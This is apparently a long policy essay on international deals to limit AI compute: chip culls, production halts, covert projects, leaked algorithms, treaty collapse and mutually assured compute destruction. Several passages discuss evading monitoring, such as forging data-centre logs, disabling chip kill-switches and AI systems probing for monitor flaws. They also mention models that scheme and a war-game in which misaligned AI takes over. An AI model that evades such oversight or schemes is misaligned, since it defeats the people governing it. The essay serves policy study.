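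The missile treaties show how inspectors can count and destroy things, but they offer little guidance on persuading owners to give up profitable equipment. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, notes that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies do most AI development. He also compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that countries agreed to phase out in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time, and he guesses that the AI chip industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude (roughly 30 times) larger. Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue, at an annual rate of about $356 billion, is 36 times the CFC figure, which is close to his guess.

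#### Is there a way to dilute a chip?

Uranium is an important exception. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 of them. Russian plants diluted it from about 90% uranium-235 to less than 5%, the level used in ordinary power reactors. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of those twenty years, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and Russia earned money from its disarmament.

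Dilution worked because it made the uranium useless for weapons without destroying its civilian value. A country would need a large enrichment plant to reverse the process, and reactors soon used up the fuel. An equivalent for chips would leave them able to run models for customers but make them bad at training new ones.

Chips could be locked so that they run only approved models. This would preserve most services, but a government that kept the chips might break the lock in secret, and doing so would not require a large facility like a uranium enrichment plant. The approved models would also become outdated. If the lock allowed updates, customers could get corrected models, but an attacker could try to use the update process to install forbidden ones.

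Removing the fast connections that large training runs need may be closer to diluting uranium. Inspectors could see whether the cables and switches were gone, but the owner could buy new ones, so inspectors would have to keep returning. Uranium needed much less monitoring once a reactor had burned it.

Sealed storage is simpler because inspectors would lock the chips in a warehouse and check the seals from time to time, without needing to know anything about AI research. Customers would lose the same services as in a cull, but owners could get their chips back if the deal ended, and the parties would have a reserve if the deal broke down. The chips would lose value in storage, though. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a stored chip would be worth about 45% of its original price after three years and 27% after five. Storage therefore saves a lot of money if the deal is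 short, but much less if it is long.

### Who pays

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which would bear the direct loss if the chips were destroyed. Google alone owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. It has other profitable businesses to absorb the loss, but a smaller cloud company that had borrowed to buy its chips would still owe the money after destroying them. Its lenders could no longer seize the chips if it defaulted.

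Customers with long contracts would also dispute what they owed. Meta has agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing power through 2031. If CoreWeave had to destroy half its chips, lawmakers implementing the treaty would have to decide whether Meta still owed the full amount.

Owners could recover part of their loss through higher rents. If half the chips were destroyed and rents doubled, an owner left with half its chips would earn as much as before. Customers would pay the same total for half the computing power. A government that also paid owners the full replacement price would compensate them for a loss they had largely passed on to customers.

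Countries with few chips would lose services and have little say in the deal. Scher describes the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear power. A comprehensive deal could offer a similar exchange, and Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join. The parties to a destruction deal would have fewer chips to share. A country outside the deal that owned many chips could profit by renting them out at the new, higher price.

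#### Compensation and the chip makers

If the United States held 72–80% of the world's chips, paying owners there the full replacement price for half of those chips would cost $225–250 billion. Promising this would encourage companies to buy more chips before the destruction began, because the government would bear the risk. Paying only for chips that owners had registered by the date of signing would avoid this. Krueger's idea of paying above the market price for unaccounted-for chips makes sense as an exception, since the money could persuade owners to declare hidden chips. The offer would have to be limited to chips made before the signing, or people would buy new ones to hand in.

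Chip makers have little reason to oppose a single cull. Owners would need to replace the destroyed chips and would probably order from Nvidia, unless they feared that governments would soon destroy the new ones too. Plan A would also suit chip makers fairly well because it expands the stock of computing power, though they could sell only to licensed buyers.

A halt to production would eliminate most of a business with revenue of $89 billion a quarter, and investors would lose much more than the price of the destroyed chips. Nvidia's market value was about $4 trillion in August 2025, thirteen times the cost of replacing half the world's stock of AI chips. Governments might refuse to compensate shareholders for profits the company had not yet earned, but Nvidia and its investors would then probably fight the deal. Chip makers could most easily accept a cull that left their factories running,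 but new chips would make up for the destroyed ones within months.

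## Secret projects and better algorithms

Either deal can fail without anyone openly breaking it. A government could run a secret project on chips it never declared, and researchers could discover methods that get more out of every remaining chip. Each problem makes the other worse, because the people running a covert project can read published research much more easily than they can buy hardware.

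### A hidden stock after a cull

A cull destroys only the chips that inspectors have counted. Suppose a covert project holds 0.5% of the world's original stock, and everyone else has about 200 times as many chips as the project. Destroying 90% of the counted chips would reduce that ratio to about 20, and destroying 99% would reduce it to about 2.

The table shows the same calculation for larger hidden stocks. Each entry is the number of counted chips left for every hidden chip, assuming all countries take part in the cull.

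| Hidden share of the original stock | No cull | 50% cull | 90% cull | 99% cull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 66 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 3% | 32 | 16 | 3 | 0.3 |

A member of the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute (the median estimate). The Plan A co-author who cites this figure thinks an American project could probably hide about as much, though the team has studied that case less closely. At the end of 2025, 0.5% of the world's compute was about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

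The 1.5% is the same group's estimate of the share of chips that governments would fail to trace. If it covers untraced chips everywhere, the two figures are consistent when one covert project gathers about a third of those chips. Astral Codex Ten instead applies the 1.5% to a hypothetical country that hides that share of its own compute. China has 8% of the world's compute in the AI Futures Project's split, so its hidden compute would be only 0.12% of the world total.

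The 3% is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025, about 660,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese project could reach 0.5% by collecting one in six of these chips. The government would have to take them secretly from many commercial buyers, but 0.5% does not look like an upper limit.

A covert project would catch up with a single company sooner than with the rest of the world combined. A 90% cull would have cut OpenAI's end-2025 fleet to about 174,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI still used half of them for research, it would have 87,000 for that purpose, while a covert project that did only research could use all of its 110,000. Running at half their peak speed, the covert project's chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in under eight weeks. The project would still need training data and good researchers, whom it would have to recruit in secret.

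If the factories kept running after a 90% cull, everyone else would again have 200 times as many chips as the covert project within about eight months. Halting production would prevent this recovery, but it would also leave everyone else with no more than twenty times as many chips as the covert project. One reader of Plan A believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. That would hurt a covert project that couldn't buy replacements, though in a complete halt the legal owners couldn't replace their chips either.

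### How likely a covert project is to win

Plan A includes a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By the start of 2029, the world in this scenario has about 200 million, roughly half of which are used for AI research. One reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do work that the open developers had been about to finish in one. A member of the Plan A team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it.

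The arithmetic supports that answer. The covert project has a 200th of the open developers' research compute. By the AI Futures Project's relation between compute and research speed, which nobody has tested over so wide a range, it would progress about 41 times more slowly. Without outside help, it would need about four decades to match one year of the open developers' work. Leaked algorithms could shorten this a great deal, so an estimate of somewhat more than ten years is not absurdly long. If 90% of AI chips were destroyed instead, a project with 0.5% of the original stock would be only about 8 times slower than everyone else combined. If 99% were destroyed, it would be about 1.6 times slower.

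The Plan A co-author estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the parties to act. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog post, the scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and moving fast enough to win. The two estimates are compatible because the first also counts near misses and covers more than one version of events.

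The reader who quotes the passage objects that a low chance of victory might not deter China from cheating. China would gain by signing the deal and breaking it as long as the deal slowed the United States, even if the secret project never won. This is a fair point about motives, but if American inspectors found the project, the United States would probably stop slowing down and China would lose that gain.

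#### When legal AI stands still

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, a reader suggested dismantling the chip supply chain, much as Krueger does, and also dispersing the industry's teams so their knowledge would be lost. A reply from the project's side (the writer refers to "our" models of progress and secret sites) called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But it objected that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain an advantage if legal AI were frozen, whereas it would gain little while legal AI kept advancing.

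In the reply's hypothetical scenario, it is 2040 and talks on restarting AI development are stuck. Since 2030 the covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient, and it is a few years away from automating AI research. It has had a decade to catch up with a fixed standard. The writer was unsure how such a case would turn out.

The reader who proposed the dismantling is less afraid of covert projects, because governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would clearly be serious about stopping AI. The reader thinks spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a secret project, and that other countries would then probably bomb it. A covert AI would also need factories, robots and more chips to gain military power, and building them in a world without them would attract attention. Under Plan A, it could instead try to take over some of the huge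 data centres and robot factories that would already exist.

That last argument is the strongest because it doesn't require governments to be sincere. The belief that neither side would try to cheat is weaker because, as another commenter points out, each country can gain power by building stronger AI than the treaty allows, however dangerous it thinks AI is. A more frightened government would agree to a lower limit but might still exceed it.

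Plan A also creates a risk that declared chips will be misused. As its legal stock of compute grows, more companies and countries have enough for a very fast intelligence explosion. Forethought's critique warns that a single project that set one off in secret could have superintelligence within a week. Inspectors would need to notice the misuse within days. A destruction deal with a production limit leaves far less compute to misuse.

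### What better algorithms do to a chip limit

MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. One reader of Plan A puts normal software improvement lower, at 1.6 to 2 times a year, or 100 to 1,000 times a decade. The pace could also increase if AI systems take over the research, so a factor of six is worth trying as well.

Suppose the parties cut the world's chips to a tenth and allow no new ones. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then after 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) the remaining chips can train any model that the original stock could have trained at the start. If it falls sixfold each year, this takes 1.3 years. If new chips were still made at the old rate, the threefold case would take about five months.

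Fewer chips would probably slow the research too. The table shows how long the tenfold cut would last if research slowed fivefold, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's relation between compute and research speed.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed, before the cull | Research at full speed | Research three times slower | Research five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
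| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |

The evidence for a slowdown of this size consists mostly of informed guesses. The commenter who thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale would expect a large effect. The writer who imagined the covert project in 2040 apparently expects one too. In that scenario, the project has 100,000 chips and every reason to hurry, but the improvement is only ten to a hundred times over a decade, or 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. At three times a year, it would be about 59,000 times over the decade.

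AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects the opposite. He writes that progress towards human-level AI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish what they find. Once they discover the right new approach, he thinks, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, a shortage of chips would hardly delay the discovery, and neither deal would control what followed. In response to this kind of worry, a member of the AI Futures Project says that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. Their rarity is less reassuring over several decades, because there is more time for one to occur.

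A better algorithm helps legal and secret developers alike, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. But it lets a covert project reach a dangerous level with the chips it already has. If public research kept reducing the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then after five years 110,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what would take about 27 million today, which is more than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

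### Banning research or publishing it

MIRI's draft deals with this by banning some research on general-purpose AI and monitoring the rest. If the ban holds, a covert project has fewer discoveries to copy and must make more of its own. But inspectors could easily miss a small violation, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper.

One participant in the discussion of Plan A wants to go further by stopping researchers from sharing discoveries. Only people with a security clearance could work with advanced methods, and sharing those methods would be a serious crime. The United States already restricts knowledge about military radar and nuclear weapons in this way. The participant argues that most AI breakthroughs spread because their discoverers gave them away, as Google's researchers did when they published the transformer. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories,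 and American officials in Chinese ones, so neither government would need to suspect the other of using secrecy to get ahead.

Another commenter objected that, under this arrangement, if somebody discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it at once and each could secretly use it. The proposer agreed that this would be disastrous and estimated a 95% chance of human extinction within three years of such a discovery, even if both governments kept it from everyone else. On that view, secrecy helps only by delaying the discovery.

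#### What leaks under Plan A

Plan A favours almost the reverse. Companies would publish nearly all of their training code and methods, while trained models and some of the data would stay inside guarded data centres. The Plan A co-author estimates how much of the resulting progress a covert project could use under this arrangement and under two more secretive ones.

| Arrangement | Algorithms and data that leak | Trained models that leak | All progress a covert project can use |
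|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all research | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Researchers work behind a guarded boundary, and auditors release edited reports | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Researchers stay inside and send out almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training with more compute. A covert project can get the second half only by stealing the trained models. Under open publication it therefore gets half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. (The co-author's own table labels the algorithm figures as shares defended, but the totals work only if they are shares leaked, which is also how the project's transparency plan gives them.)

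The middle arrangement leaks so much because researchers go home. The transparency plan predicts that anyone who regularly enters and leaves a guarded site will carry out most of the important ideas, which are often short enough to memorise. A RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights also stresses that attackers have many ways to get secrets that people hold. The main defence it describes is to divide knowledge among teams, but stronger protection makes an organisation harder to run.

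Models are much easier to guard because they are so large. Under open publication, about one megabyte a second could leave a research site, and a public record would keep a copy of everything that did. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so it could still be copied out at that speed in under twelve days. The limit therefore protects models only if they grow much larger or somebody notices the theft in the public record.

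Plan A accepts the extra leakage because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than covert projects, and open research would let outside experts check whether the rules are sensible. It also aims to leave less to leak, since regulators would hold back new algorithms and companies would gain little from inventions that their competitors could copy the same day. But publication can't be undone, so if the parties later decided that openness had been a mistake, every covert project would already have the methods. One reader adds that people could use new techniques to improve models that anyone can already download.

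The hope of holding back algorithms is the least convincing part of this. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry describes how it might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Outside academics suspect that the method also makes the model smarter, but standard tests don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Two months later there are signs that it may make models more likely to scheme, and the president has to persuade other world leaders to give up something their companies already use.

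Each step in this fictional story is ordinary. Its author doubts that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than half. If the compute needed for a given capability would otherwise fall threefold each year, halving the rate of progress would make it fall about 1.7-fold a year, and a covert project's fixed stock of chips would become ten times as useful in a little over four years.

#### No rule at all

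A destruction deal contains no rules on research. Companies could publish their methods or keep them secret, as they do now, and no inspector would be able to notice a dangerous discovery. The deal affects algorithms only by making experiments scarcer. That might slow research more reliably than a panel of regulators would, because researchers could persuade a panel to allow an experiment that a shortage of chips would prevent. It would also push the remaining research towards methods that need little compute, which are the ones a covert project could use.

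The parties could also ban the publication of such methods, but they would need access to laboratories to enforce the ban. A government that granted this access would be accepting much of the intrusion that made a comprehensive deal unattractive.

### Countries outside the deal and ordinary hardware

A country that has not signed the agreement doesn't need to hide its AI projects. In the AI Futures Project's breakdown, countries other than the United States and China hold 12% of the world's compute, 24 times as much as a covert project with 0.5%. Astral Codex Ten describes bringing these countries into Plan A as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because none of them can do much with AI. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan would eventually cover every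 country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

The blogger's confidence is reasonable for a deal in which legal compute grows and chip makers sell only to licensed buyers. If American and Chinese compute grew tenfold while outsiders received no new chips, the outsiders' share would fall from 12% to a little over 1%. If the United States and China instead destroyed 99% of their chips, outsiders would hold almost 14 times as much compute as the two countries combined.

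Ordinary computers would become a problem more slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that 5–10% of the world's phones and computers would be needed to supply enough compute for a leading model. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, that share would shrink to 0.2–0.4% after three years. That is still a vast number of machines with slow connections between them, and the leading models would have advanced by then unless a deal had frozen them. But a limit based on a fixed level of danger would become harder to enforce each year.

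If consumer hardware grows to about twice its present level, Plan A suggests tradable permits for it, or redesigned chips that cannot train AI. Readers doubted that such a redesign was possible, because graphics and AI rely on the same kind of mathematics. A chip maker could probably make consumer chips inefficient at training, but someone with enough of them could still train a model. MIRI's inspectors could lower the size at which a cluster must be declared, but they would then have to enter more universities and small businesses. Under a destruction deal, the parties would have to decide whether to destroy hardware that people bought for games or video editing. Developers who had just lost most of their AI chips would also have a much stronger reason to find out what AI work that hardware can do.

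## What happens if the agreement collapses

Even if no secret project brings down an AI deal, it could end because a government openly leaves. The race would then resume with the chips and algorithms that existed at the time. A comprehensive deal and a destruction deal could leave very different stocks of chips, which matters a lot if you doubt that treaties last.

### How long arms agreements last

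New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. It allowed one five-year extension, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in January 2021 (Belfer Center, *Post New START*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world had no binding limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century (*Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*, 2026).

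New START was formally in force for fifteen years, but Russia suspended it in February 2023. The Atlantic Council (2026) calls it a "hollow shell" from then on, so it functioned for closer to twelve years. Russia offered to keep to the main limits informally after the treaty expired. The United States had not replied by the time it expired, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Twelve days later, a senior State Department official said he knew of no informal agreement to observe the limits, as RFE/RL's *New START* reports.

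START and New START together lasted a few decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is a good record by arms-control standards, and far longer than the Iran nuclear deal lasted before the United States left it under a new president. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years, partly because some strategists came to find them too constraining. A limit on AI could meet the same objection, because it would constrain an industry that both countries expect to make them rich.

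The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, which looks reasonable given this history. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and a deal would have a 13% chance of failing within two years and an 82% chance within 25. The risk would probably rise over time, since there would be more to gain from breaking the deal as AI improved. MIRI's draft might have to last for decades, and even at the constant rate it would probably fail in that time.

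Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might favour a long shutdown over Plan A if he became convinced that stable deals could last that long. The Plan A co-author who estimated the odds of a great future thinks a breakdown is a bigger risk than a covert project because it is much more likely, even though it would probably turn out slightly less badly.

### A faster race than the one the deal stopped

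Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A, which Forethought published in July 2026, starts with how much compute the plan adds while holding back software. In the AI Futures Project's projection, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then more slowly. Davidson estimates from this that compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040.

He then applies the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The last column of the table uses the lower figure tried earlier, three times faster.

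| When the race resumes | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed, compared with 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 | The same, on the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

These figures apply one rule of thumb to a ten-thousandfold increase, and nobody has tested it over anything like that range. Some research steps that take a month surely couldn't be done in an hour. The calculation also counts all the compute in the world, whereas a single country would have only part of it, and it assumes that nobody destroys the new chips when the deal fails. Even so, a six-week race would leave governments very little time to notice a problem and respond.

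Published algorithms that regulators judged too dangerous to use would also build up. A government that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once. Knowing this, each government would have a reason to break it first if it suspected that another was about to.

#### When the build-up matters little

Davidson thinks the build-up is a minor drawback for anyone already very pessimistic. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But suppose that, without a deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A's extra chips could then cause an explosion.

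People who agree about how fast the race would be can still disagree about whether the deal is wise, because they differ on how likely catastrophe is without one. As a rough example, suppose the deal has a 50% chance of holding and cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5% if it does. For someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10%, the deal is worth having only if the risk after a collapse is below 15%. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 80% should accept it even if a collapse meant certain catastrophe, because the overall risk would still fall to 52.5%.

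#### Who would be ahead

The build-up would also narrow the American lead over China. In the AI Futures Project's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The United States would then have less than twice as much compute as China, down from ten times as much.

If an American intelligence explosion would have taken one year in 2030, then by the project's rule a Chinese one would have taken about five. After a collapse in 2040, the American one would take about 25 hours and the Chinese one about 37. The exact hours mean little, but the gap would narrow under any similar rule. China would also know all the published algorithms. Davidson worries that China could end up dominant because it has the stronger industrial base, though he doesn't consider the objection decisive. Kokotajlo correctly stresses that the United States keeps its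 lead in compute throughout the scenario, but he leaves out how much the lead shrinks.

Friedman thinks the same feature would make the deal harder to get signed. Access and time to catch up would attract China, but they are the concessions the United States is least likely to make, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

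The AI Futures Project knew about this danger, which Davidson had raised when he commented on a draft, and designed an arrangement to limit it. Each side would be able to destroy the chips that the other had added since the deal began. The arrangement has several parts:

1. Each country sets aside an agreed reserve of chips that its rivals can't reach. The reserves follow the shares that countries held before the deal.
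2. Countries build their new data centres close to their rivals. In the scenario, American ones go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.
3. Engineers design the new chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a permission code. China sends the codes for American chips, and the United States sends them for Chinese chips.
4. If one side breaks the deal, the other stops sending codes. It can also move to seize the data centres within its reach, and the owner would presumably wreck its own chips rather than lose them.
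5. The injured side must expect the same treatment in return. Both countries then fall back on their reserves, at roughly the old balance of compute.

Kokotajlo recommends both the codes and the vulnerable sites, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Codes can be used without bloodshed, but somebody might have secretly built a way around them. Keeping troops near a data centre is a cruder method but is hard to fool. The choice of location is meant to keep a crisis from becoming a war. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, that could easily start a world war. If the sites were in neutral countries far from both rivals, the two armies might fight over them, or neither might bother to attack.

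Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host the data centres. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would want the role, since a host would get money and a say in how AI develops. It would also get the power to destroy the data centres on its territory, which he recognises as a large concession. He expects hard bargaining over who should have that power and thinks the talks could fail because of it.

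The size of the reserves is also unsettled. The Plan A co-author describes them as a smaller, less frightening amount of compute, in proportions that reflect the old balance. The co-author would also let the parties add useful but fairly safe things, which might include models built by safer, less efficient methods and chips that can run only those models.

#### A relative of mutual assured AI malfunction

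In 2025 a group of American writers on AI policy described mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give that rival overwhelming power, and fear of sabotage would discourage every state from seeking such power. The proposal calls for states to warn clearly how a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and be open about what happens inside those centres. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* classes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of MAIM.

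MAIM and Plan A share a weakness, since both depend on a government's willingness to act. But under MAIM, a government could sabotage data centres without any treaty, and their owner might have tried to protect them. Under Plan A, the parties agree beforehand on what each may destroy and make those targets easy to destroy, so an attack should need less force and be less likely to be misunderstood.

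### Three ways the threat could fail

#### Detecting a breach in time

If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to notice it may be too late. Davidson points out that the cheating country could copy its models and methods elsewhere just before it lost its data centres, and so start the next race with a lead. It might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring equipment. He proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but admits that people trying to strengthen the equipment have to look for the same flaws.

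In response, Kokotajlo proposes publishing the activity of research data centres as it happens. A company can do a lot between monthly audits, but rivals and outside scientists could read public logs within hours. This would work well against a company that broke the rules openly, but much less well against a government that had learned to forge the logs, which is the case Davidson has in mind.

#### Destroying the chips in time

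A country about to win the race could disable the shut-off mechanism on its chips beforehand and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson proposes banning that country from any military presence in or near the host country. Two separate methods of destruction also help, because the cheating country would have to defeat both.

A third power complicates the arrangement. Suppose Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach and some within America's. Neither country could then destroy all of Europe's chips alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could together plan an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

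#### Choosing to destroy them

Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's fear that an attack would bring retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the injured side from punishing the side that cheated, because the injured side would lose its own data centres in return.

Punishing the United States for cheating might not even help China win. If China responded, the American lead in compute would grow from less than two to one back to ten to one, because the reserves are divided according to the countries' old shares of compute. China would have made an enormous sacrifice and ended up weaker relative to the United States.

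Destruction would also mean giving up a larger share of the world's compute each year. If the reserves equalled the 2030 stock, destruction would leave the world with about 1% of its compute in 2033 and 0.01% in 2040. Davidson adds that much of the new robot industry would have to be destroyed along with the chip factories, which by then would mean losing most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and considers that useful, because he doesn't want governments to destroy each other's compute over a tariff. If a project frightened them only moderately, they would use ordinary diplomatic pressure. They would destroy compute only as a last resort, to stop something they feared even more than the loss.

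The difficult cases are the ambiguous ones. Kokotajlo imagines a new American president who favours AI, after alignment research has made real progress. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unsure, but they think things will probably go well and won't wreck their economies to stop something that only might be dangerous. The United States goes ahead, and everyone hopes the companies are right.

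He argues that this would still be better than today's situation, since the world would have had several more years to study the problem. That seems fair as a comparison with no deal, but it does not address Davidson's complaint that, in this case, the explosion would run on a hundred or more times as much compute as it would have without the deal. The outcome would depend on whether governments had judged the risk correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators would make poor decisions.

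Davidson suggests the drastic fix of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but hesitation also protects against false alarms. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance over a decade would be almost 10%.

### Chips are easier to add than to remove

Davidson argues for starting with better software and a ban on new compute because that choice would be easier to reverse. The parties don't yet know whether they could detect a breach quickly, whether they could eliminate covert projects, or whether anyone would carry out the threat of destruction. They could build more chips later if these things went well, but if they built first and these things went badly, they would have to persuade owners to demolish very expensive data centres and factories.

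Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres. But he thinks the argument about keeping options open also applies in the other direction, because governments can destroy chips, but once companies had developed AI systems that learned in a new way, the world would always know how to make them.

He also suspects that more of the danger comes from changes in how AI works than from increases in scale. Larger models of a familiar kind, or more copies of them, would be only slightly riskier than existing ones, but a new design could defeat the methods used to control the old one. Extra compute would also let developers meet the added computing needs of making AI safe, which would be difficult with a fixed stock of chips.

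Davidson accepts that progress through compute is probably safer while it lasts, but replies that people will eventually have to make the harder designs safe too, and might do so with help from the weaker AI they already trust. To keep software from helping covert projects, he would favour algorithms that work only on a large scale and tailor them to the legal chips so that they run badly on others. He is unsure which path is safer and only leans towards starting with software.

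His argument is strongest for the first few years, when nobody would have tested the machinery for destroying chips. It then weakens for two reasons. If chip makers dismissed their engineers and closed production lines, it would be harder to build more compute. Models would also keep improving, so a race restarted with the old stock of chips would have less progress left to make.

### When a destruction deal collapses

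Withdrawing from an agreement to destroy chips would undo less than withdrawing from a cap, because a later president could not restore chips that had already been destroyed. The agreement could still fail if a party refuses to start destroying its chips or stops partway, or if any limit on making new chips ends.

If one party refused to destroy its chips when the agreement required it, the world would be roughly where it would have been without a deal, except that both sides might have stockpiled chips in the meantime. Destroying chips in matched batches would limit the damage if the process stopped midway. If each side destroyed 90% of its chips in ten equal steps, a side that went first would risk losing at most 9% of its original stock without the other side doing the same.

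The table compares what would be left if each arrangement started with the same stock of chips and ended after three years. The last column is based on an explosion that would have lasted one year on that starting stock, with the simplifying assumption that no more chips arrive after the collapse.

| Arrangement | Compute after three years, compared with the start | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
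| Plan A, and nobody destroys the new chips | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| Plan A, and both sides fall back on reserves equal to the starting stock | the same | 1 year |
| No new chips, nothing destroyed | the same | 1 year |
| 90% cull, factories keep running | 15 times | 8 weeks |
| 90% cull, no new chips | a tenth | 5 years |

Destroying chips while the factories keep running is barely relevant to this comparison, because it would slow research by only months, and the explosion could easily have happened before the three years were up. The five years in the last row assume that the factories stay closed. If they returned to their old pace on the day of the collapse, the explosion would take about 14 months, compared with about nine if nobody had destroyed any chips. Most of the protection would therefore come from the time the factories took to restart.

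Destroying most AI chips would also make it more rewarding to restart production secretly. At the old pace, a month's production would add about 8% to the original stock. If every country had destroyed 90% of its chips, the same output would add about 80% to what the world had left. Inspectors would have few factories to watch, but they would need to detect a restart at any one of them.

#### The race to rebuild

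The country that could get new chips fastest would gain most. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures for each country's share of compute, destroying 90% of chips would leave the United States with 8 units of compute and China with 0.8. Suppose American buyers then received 80 new units in nine months, while Huawei, cut off from foreign supply, produced 4% as much. The United States would have 88 units and China 4, increasing the American lead from 10 times China's compute to 22 times. China would know this when it signed, so it might want to keep a reserve of finished chips.

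The American advantage depends on Taiwan, though, and Kokotajlo names a war over the island as one way a deal might break down. In that case neither side could count on TSMC, and the race would depend on weaker manufacturers such as Intel and SMIC.

Either government could also give all its remaining chips to a single developer. If an agreement had destroyed 90% of AI chips at the end of 2025, the US government could have used an emergency order to give OpenAI all the remaining American chips, restoring its fleet to about its old size. Customers would have lost nearly all their AI services, but a government that believed it was in a race for survival might accept that.

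#### What the parties did with the time

The state of safety research when the agreement collapses matters as much as the number of chips. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten of them began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. In one of these, the players cut the compute used for AI development but couldn't see how the rest was being used. They made little progress on alignment over several years, because few people could work with the AI systems and the systems couldn't help with the research. A new administration then removed the limits, the race went very fast, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks roughly two games ended this way.

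Two games with invented players are weak evidence about real governments, but they show how a compute limit could gain time that is then wasted. Destroying chips and then banning new ones could fail in the same way. Plan A's monitored laboratories would make much better use of the same years, provided that the extra chips didn't then make the race unmanageable.

### Deals that combine both approaches

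The two governments could start with a cull, counting their chips and destroying a share, and then develop the inspection equipment needed to monitor a comprehensive deal. That deal could reuse the shared count, and inspectors would have fewer chips to watch. But the equipment would take one or two years to develop, and new chips would replace the destroyed ones sooner than that, so the parties would have to limit production from the start.

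This order is politically risky. Chip owners who had just taken a large loss might fight a second agreement, and politicians might feel they had already dealt with the problem. Safety researchers would also be without the destroyed chips, which they could have used once the monitored deal began.

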